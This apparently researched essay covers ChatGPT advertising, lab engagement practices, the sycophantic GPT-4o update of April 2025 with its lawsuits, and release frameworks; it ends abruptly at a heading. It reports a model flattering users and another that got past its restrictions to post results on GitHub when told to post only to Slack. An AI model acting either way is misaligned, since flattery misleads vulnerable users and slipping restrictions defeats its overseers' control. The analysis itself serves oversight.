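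The number of ChatGPT advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that adverts were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year in August. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping, so the latest figure may be a seasonal peak.

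Adverts are still a small part of OpenAI's income. Even if they earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from February to July and $3 billion from August to December, which is certainly too generous, they would bring in about $1.75 billion, or 5% of the roughly $35 billion that OpenAI projected for 2026. Most of the rest comes from subscriptions and business customers. Advertising makes up 72% of Alphabet's revenue and 98% of Meta's.

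OpenAI published principles for its adverts before the test. It promised that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data, and that users could turn off personalisation. It said it would keep adverts away from people under 18 and from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. OpenAI could keep that promise and still pursue a target for daily users, because someone who uses the app for one minute a day counts the same as someone who uses it for three hours.

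Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began. In an essay for the New York Times explaining why, she compared OpenAI's course with Facebook's. She worried that the company was building a business that would reward it for later breaking the principles, though she expected the first adverts to follow them and did not think adverts were wrong in themselves. Facebook had promised its users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but abandoned both promises as it grew. People had also told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them.

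Hitzig's argument is a forecast that ten months of adverts can't confirm or refute. She proposed ways to keep it from coming true, such as giving an independent body binding power over how the company uses conversations, or charging businesses more to pay for free users. A promise that only the company can enforce is weakest when its revenue depends most on adverts, so it hasn't been tested much while adverts bring in only 5% of revenue.

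Adverts can't explain what OpenAI did before it ran any. Turley's usage tracking began three years before the first advert, and the A/B tests, the flattering update of April 2025 and the goal for daily users also came before it. OpenAI might have been preparing for adverts all along. Friar said in December 2024 that the company was considering them but added that it had no active plans, and by then the tracking was nearly two years old. The order of events is at least as consistent with OpenAI first building a mass consumer product, then hiring people who knew how to run one, and finally adopting the way such products usually make money.

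### How the laboratories compare

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no adverts, and it advertised the decision during the Super Bowl. It argued that even adverts kept separate from Claude's answers would give the company a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often. It did not rule out changing its mind, but said it would explain its reasons if it did.

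The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training Claude says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled. A model may not live up to these statements of intent, but they rule out in writing the goal most distinctive of advertising companies.

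Anthropic runs experiments on its customers. In March 2026 a subscriber complained that the company had secretly changed how Claude Code planned its work. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had shortened Claude Code's plans for a few thousand people to see whether they would reach their usage limits less often, and had ended the test because the change made little difference. The next month Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from its $20 subscription for about 2% of new customers. The first test was meant to help people get more from their subscriptions, and the second was about price. Neither was meant to keep people talking for longer, but Anthropic had not asked the customers in either test for their consent.

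Anthropic also has people from social media. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, became its head of product in 2024, and Ami Vora, who had spent many years at Meta, took over that role in 2026.

Of the frontier laboratories, Google DeepMind has the closest tie to advertising, because Google's adverts fund it. Yet its head, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for adverts in the Gemini chatbot and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved to adverts so early. Google can wait because it already sells adverts beside the AI answers in its search engine.

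Reports about Meta fit the suspicion best. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document containing more than 200 pages of rules for its chatbots. The document, which legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real, said those passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them. Employees told Horwitz the rules reflected an emphasis on engagement, and two of them said Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

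Elon Musk's xAI has been accused of something similar. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that the company had loosened limits on sexual content in its chatbot, Grok, to make it more popular, and that Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds". This tracks time in conversation, which is about as pure a measure of engagement as a company could choose. By then xAI had merged with X (formerly Twitter), which sells adverts, but Musk had not made his career in advertising.

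| Laboratory | Tie to advertising | Engagement with its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refuses adverts, but has hired product leaders from Meta | Constitution rejects it as a goal |
| OpenAI | Many former Meta staff, adverts since February 2026 | Target for daily users, but a promise not to optimise for time spent |
| Google DeepMind | Belongs to an advertising company | No comparable reports of a target |
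| Meta | Nearly all of its revenue | Employees say it influenced the rules |
| xAI | Merged with a social network that sells adverts | Reported measure of time in conversation |

Meta and Anthropic fit the theory that contact with advertising shaped laboratories' practices, but Google DeepMind does not. It has had far more contact with advertising than OpenAI, and for much longer, yet the reports of engagement targets concern OpenAI. That may be because less has leaked from Google. The use of A/B tests doesn't distinguish the laboratories, because Anthropic runs them too.

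What a company sells seems to matter more than the habits its staff bring from earlier jobs. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and programmers, who pay for finished work and gain nothing from a longer conversation. OpenAI, Meta and xAI have competed hard for consumers' attention. Krieger and Vora offer a small test, since they brought long experience of social media to Anthropic. If people kept their habits regardless of the job, Anthropic should have started designing its products to increase daily use when they arrived, but so far there is little sign that it has.

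## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and the harm counted afterwards

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI had judged the model largely by users' average reactions and tested it on a small number of people, then fixed the fault after releasing the model to everyone else.

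The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), within a week. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How users' ratings became part of training

OpenAI makes a ChatGPT model in three stages. It trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals reward answers for being correct, helpful, safe, popular with users or in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

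The April update added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Because training requires scores for answers no user has seen, developers usually train a second model on stored ratings to predict how a user would rate a new answer. OpenAI hasn't described its version in detail, but a predictor of this kind closely resembles a click predictor, since both estimate how likely a person is to press a button. Training then uses the predicted ratings to change how the model writes, whereas an advertising system uses predicted clicks to choose which existing advert to show.

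The effect depends on how much weight the new signal gets. Suppose there are only two signals, and the ratings have weight w:

total reward = (1 − w) × quality score + w × predicted user rating

Someone asks whether a poor business idea is a good one, and the model writes two answers. The scores here are invented.

| | Quality score | Predicted rating | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
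| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes the model more flattering in similar conversations. Something like this seems to have happened in April. OpenAI believes its changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

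A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people often give it long before they can know whether the advice was good. Someone might approve of an answer that calls their business plan brilliant, then lose their savings on it a year later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

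### The checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check, the first of which is offline evaluation on stored examples. These tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI ran before a release measured sycophancy specifically, although the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

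In the second check, which staff call a "vibe check", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged whether it behaved well. The third, safety evaluation, could block a launch, but it mostly covered ways a malicious user might do harm and the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For the most capable models, it also covered help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

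The last step was a small A/B test, in which OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a candidate known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI after Nick Turley introduced usage tracking.

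The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the people deciding on the release could have had a specific warning as well as a vague unease.

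OpenAI says it had to decide whether its testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update, HH, because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The choice would have been reasonable at many web companies, where A/B tests have repeatedly shown that experts misjudge which ideas will work. But an A/B result is a reason to overrule experts only on what the test measures. The testers had complained that HH flattered people, and people tend to like flattery and come back for more. So the A/B result was roughly what someone would expect if the testers were right.

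### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the release, and Sam Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw it, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
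| Monday 28 April | It starts returning users to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes its detailed account |

This was a quick response for a service with 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, by the developer Willison (2025), compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality. But OpenAI noticed the fault quickly because it was easy to see. One user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Users posted examples like this because they could tell the praise was absurd.

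People who believed the praise had less reason to complain. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The emails were an early sign of trouble, but their senders would probably have looked like satisfied customers in a count of user feedback.

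The rollback also didn't remove the problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to return to an older, less flattering model because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What OpenAI did about its promises

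In May, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or false statements, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

There is evidence that OpenAI kept part of this promise. Its technical report on GPT-5, published with the model in August 2025, included a sycophancy test on which the new main model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In October, the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025).

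The October figures also show how often the August model fell short of OpenAI's standards in a test of more than a thousand deliberately difficult conversations on each subject.

| Subject | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

These scores don't show how often GPT-5 failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. But the company had released the August version three months after promising to treat behaviour as a reason to block launches. A Stanford psychiatrist who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o for the advocacy group Common Sense Media said GPT-5 was safer and better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

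OpenAI's most important promise was that a bad behaviour score could stop a launch, and none of this shows that one ever has. The company also faced pressure to make ChatGPT warmer. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days of removing it. In October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. That month Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people, in a message that linked to the goal for daily users.

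### Distress as a share of users

In its October post, OpenAI also estimated the percentages of users who showed signs of serious distress. The Decoder converted these percentages into numbers of people, using the company's figure of about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
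| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up, because one person may appear in several of them.

This is prevalence reporting, which Facebook had used for years to track harmful posts. Facebook likened it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. In October 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's automated systems removed only a small fraction of hate speech. Guy Rosen, a vice-president, replied that prevalence mattered more, and that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to 0.05% of views.

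Prevalence measures how much hateful content users see. It is more useful than a count of removed posts, which can rise simply because people are posting more hatred. Measuring prevalence also lets a company check whether a fix worked. OpenAI follows a similar routine of defining a problem, measuring it, changing the model and measuring again.

But Facebook was counting posts that its users had written, whereas OpenAI's own product writes half of the text in a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI therefore has to know both how many users seem ill and how often the model answered them badly. It estimated that answers falling short of its standards had become 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance, but it gave no starting rate. If the model had been mishandling a tenth of the 560,000 people, a 65% reduction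 would lower the number from 56,000 a week to 19,600, and if it had been mishandling one in a hundred, from 5,600 to 1,960.

### What the percentages leave out

Many people would be in distress whether or not ChatGPT existed. In surveys, about one American adult in 20 reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Mental health professionals told the Times that between 5% and 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Any product with 800 million users will reach many of these people, so a rate of 0.07% could occur whether the chatbot has made nobody ill or has made thousands of people worse.

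Comparing rates over time would help to separate these possibilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had published its rates without any from earlier months. If the rates had risen when GG arrived in March and fallen when GPT-5 replaced it, that would have been some evidence that the model mattered. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress that spring; its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation. The company's trial with MIT couldn't settle the question either, because all the volunteers used ChatGPT.

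Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately. Suppose that only 240,000 users a week show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them, or 216,000. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,300 other users, that adds almost 350,000 people, for a total of about 560,000. Most of the people flagged would not show these signs, even though the detector would be right about more than 99.9% of users without them. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces some false alarms. The system also misses some real cases, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

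A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could range from 560,000, if the same people appear every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week. Even if the rate stays at 0.07%, growth from 500 million to 800 million weekly users raises the number of people affected each week from 350,000 to 560,000.

The percentages are a poor measure of severity, because someone who mentions a strange belief once may count the same as someone who spends all day discussing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. That is one case for every 16 million weekly users, far too few to affect any of OpenAI's rates. Reporters found these cases one by one, so there are probably others, but a crisis during a conversation doesn't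 prove that the conversation caused it.

A rate also can't establish what level would be acceptable. OpenAI published no limit like the one aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures. To set one, the company would have to estimate how many crises the chatbot causes and how many it prevents by persuading people to get help, then decide whether preventing some crises can excuse causing others.

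### The wrongful-death lawsuits

Courts now have to decide whether ChatGPT caused harm in individual cases, the best known of which is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, alleging that ChatGPT gave him practical help with his plans. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

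OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. It called Raine's death a tragedy but said his full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people had ignored his requests for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else and had even accused Raine of breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

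The hundred referrals could help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, and the earlier illness makes causation harder to prove. But good answers don't cancel out a harmful one as they would in an average. If a pharmacist gave a customer the right medicine a hundred times and poison once, nobody would judge the pharmacist by the success rate.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 California cases, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). These cases may not all involve a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product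 Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, and five are wrongful-death claims, including Raine's.

The lawsuits have moved slowly. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

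Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits resemble the states' earlier cases against Meta. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. These are still allegations, and OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement", meaning that people return because ChatGPT is useful.

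The April update, HH, was in general use for less than a week, and none of the five people in the wrongful-death claims that The Volokh Conspiracy lists died in that time. Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before its release, and the other four died between June and August. If ChatGPT contributed to these deaths, the cause was some other version of GPT-4o, one that OpenAI had considered good enough to keep.

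### An advertising habit or a testing gap

OpenAI's handling of the update resembled the habits of a company that ranks content. Predicted approval influenced what the model wrote, the A/B test measured approval and return visits, and OpenAI gave the test result more weight than the judgement of people who had talked to the model. By releasing HH, OpenAI also came close to letting users' latest reactions decide whether an answer is good.

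Training on people's ratings, however, came from research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught programs to perform tasks by asking people which of two short clips of the program's behaviour they preferred. OpenAI later paid contractors to compare a language model's answers. The new step in April was to add ratings from ordinary users, who had no instructions to reward accuracy. OpenAI had collected this thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for years, and Willison was surprised that it seemed not to have trained on it before. A company following advertising's example would probably have done so sooner.

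Sycophancy also appears in models that were not trained on users' ratings. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, warned of models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, which had no advertising business, tested the company's models for sycophancy. They gave the models a short biography of an imaginary user, including the user's opinions, and then asked a contested question. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time. Models trained only to predict text did this too.

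OpenAI may simply have lacked a test for flattery. Its safety evaluations could already block launches but its checks on personality could not, and any company can leave a gap like that by accident. Anthropic's test makes the gap harder to excuse, though it might not have caught HH, because a model can avoid copying someone's opinions about philosophy and still praise their business plan.

OpenAI's staff had also discussed the wider danger for years. In 2020 they debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, use the company's technology, because some of its users had become emotionally dependent on their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

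OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but that doesn't explain why it trusted its other test results over its testers' objections. It could have delayed the release and written a sycophancy test. Competition may have discouraged a delay, but OpenAI's own explanation was that users had liked the model. That explanation fits the common habit at ranking companies of using A/B tests to settle arguments.

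It is less clear that OpenAI learned this from advertising. Turley, who oversaw the update, had come from Dropbox and Instacart. Fidji Simo and Vijaye Raji, the most senior of the former Meta staff, joined months later. The habit also didn't extend to dangers OpenAI had already classed as safety problems, which it held to a stricter standard than what it regarded as personality. If HH had failed a blocking safety evaluation, the company's rules would have stopped the release however much users liked it.

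## Release decisions for frontier models

Severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are the hardest test of the premise that advertising's habits don't suit frontier models, because withdrawing a model, as a company can do with a chatbot that flatters users, wouldn't undo an epidemic the model had helped cause. Yet OpenAI has argued for years that releasing models early makes the world safer. Its approach, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models to the public and learn from each before releasing the next.

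### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a version about 8% of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company withheld the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts in bulk. The company released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half the size in August, and the full model in November.

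OpenAI used what it called a staged release for GPT-2, to give people time after each stage to study the model and discuss its effects. It gave selected partners the larger versions early. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought the process worth repeating. The newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported that, before the final stage, OpenAI had found no malicious use and knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm, or misuse may have gone unnoticed.

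A staged release differs from a web company's gradual rollout, in which the company gives the same new code to 1% of users, then 10%, and can withdraw it. OpenAI released a weak model to everyone, then stronger ones, and could not withdraw any of them because people had downloaded the weights.

OpenAI moved closer to web practice in June 2020, when it began offering GPT-3 through an API. The model ran on OpenAI's own computers, which let the company cut off a customer or change the model for everyone. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes private trials with small groups, reviews of customers' planned uses and limits on the number of requests.

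GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November with a weaker model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says he wanted to get the systems for serving a chatbot working before GPT-4 arrived. This is an ordinary engineering reason, though OpenAI's leaders have since presented the release as a way to let society adapt. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, after what Brockman calls a six-month delay.

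### The case for iterative deployment

The argument has four premises: progress is gradual, real use reveals what tests miss, society adapts by living with the technology, and mistakes do limited harm in the meantime. If all four hold, a series of releases is safer than building a very powerful model in secret and releasing it all at once. Benjamin Rosman worried that developers of advanced AI might have only one chance to get something right. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* raises the same concern but draws the opposite conclusion, that deploying weaker systems first makes such situations rarer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI generally smarter than humans.

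OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) that it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap but now sees it as one point in a series of improving systems. If each model differs only a little from the last, experience with one is a good guide to the next. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, replied that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

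Recent results support Trager. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Steady progress can produce a jump like this. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%, its success rate on the whole attack rises from 35% to 82%. The harm depends on whether the whole attack succeeds, so the harm a model can do may grow suddenly even when its skills improve gradually.

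OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence that real use reveals what tests miss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worried most about political propaganda, and it limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles. By 2022 it had caught hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study also found that the length limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and it may have missed skilled propagandists, who are harder to catch than careless spammers.

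OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes employees' trial of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it found a way past its restrictions and also posted them publicly on GitHub. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

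OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The episode supports that conclusion, but OpenAI learned this by monitoring use by a small group of its own staff. The need to learn from real use can therefore justify a limited trial without justifying a release to hundreds of millions of people. Even the limited trial had effects OpenAI could not reverse. It quickly closed the GitHub post, which described a faster way to train a small language model, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That did no harm, but a new method of attack could have spread the same way.

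In Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), Sam Altman argues that public releases give leaders and institutions time to react. Building AGI "in a basement" while the world walks on blindfolded, he says, would make OpenAI a bad neighbour. Institutions have reacted slowly. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 in the meantime. Legislators might have done nothing without ChatGPT, so the releases probably helped. But Altman's argument requires society to adapt as quickly as the models change, and the law has so far been too slow.

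The argument for gradual release assumes that mistakes do limited harm. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of release shifted. OpenAI thus treats the argument as temporary, but it did not specify what evidence would show that the argument no longer held. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them.

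In a 2025 post, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and linked that caution to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and helped plan GPT-2's release, replied that the belief had played no part and that the gradual release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He feared that OpenAI was coming to treat concerns as alarmist and to put the burden of proof on those who raised them, demanding "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would act.

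This objection matters because test results are often inconclusive. When they prove neither danger nor safety, a company that withholds a model only if someone proves it dangerous will release it, while a company that requires proof of safety will wait.

### Whether the idea came from the web

The early documents suggest that advertising did not shape the first release decisions. In 2019 OpenAI compared its decision on GPT-2 to debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity about publishing research that people could misuse. Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Ilya Sutskever and Brundage helped write the announcement, and none of them had made a career in advertising. The former Meta executives joined OpenAI years later.

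Altman's later language comes from start-ups. In the 2024 talk he called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and said it was important to "ship early and often". Programmers had been giving each other the same advice since at least 1997, when Eric Raymond included it in his account of how volunteers built the Linux operating system. A well-known saying among start-up founders is that anyone who isn't embarrassed by their first product launched it too late. Altman had run Y Combinator, which teaches founders to launch quickly.

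OpenAI's case for iterative deployment doesn't depend on average scores, clicks or time spent, the features most specific to advertising. The company seems to have reached its argument about society separately, then put it into practice with tools and a pace borrowed from software companies.

The need for money may also explain the pace of releases. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, written in 2024, argues that laboratories were becoming more like big technology companies because the next models might cost around $100 billion, and investors provide such sums only to companies that look normal to them. The article says the culture had not changed. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI that year, disagreed, saying safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both could be partly right, since a company that needs investors' money may reward staff who ship products. But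 if money is the main cause, hiring people with different backgrounds won't slow the releases.

### Frameworks that set conditions for release

The main alternative is a written framework that ties release to safeguards. A company names a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets the protections it must have before releasing a model with that ability. Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's promise to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities.

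Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's four biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle microbes. Level 1 covers microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because biologists usually know which microbe they are handling, while a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. Biosafety rules also exist to keep microbes inside the laboratory, but an AI company wants to release its product.

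The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy borrowed from safety cases, replacing tests chosen in advance with a positive argument that a model was far enough below a threshold. OpenAI (2023) had already adopted a similar framework, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These sources are outside advertising and the wider web industry.

The frameworks have since loosened. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and dropped the general promise to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

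The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment doesn't cover a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to rush. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

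The policy also loosens the link between evidence and individual releases. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months rather than with each model, though a model significantly more capable than its predecessors requires a separate analysis. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, and outside review is required only in limited circumstances. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but says it can't commit to doing so unilaterally.

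People disagree about whether this was a retreat. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Anthropic's defence works only if its presence at the frontier reduces danger by more than its own models add. Nobody can measure whether it does, and the company has a commercial reason to believe that it does.

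Uncertain test results make any framework harder to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the danger is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. In doubtful cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards and released the model. This is more cautious than waiting for proof of danger before adding safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

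OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an exception for competition as well. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework comes closest to proof before use, because it calls for a review of a safety case before the company launches a model that has reached a threshold, though Google's own staff judge the case. All three frameworks cover only the dangers the companies listed, which did not include the flattery in GPT-4o.

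### Less time for testing

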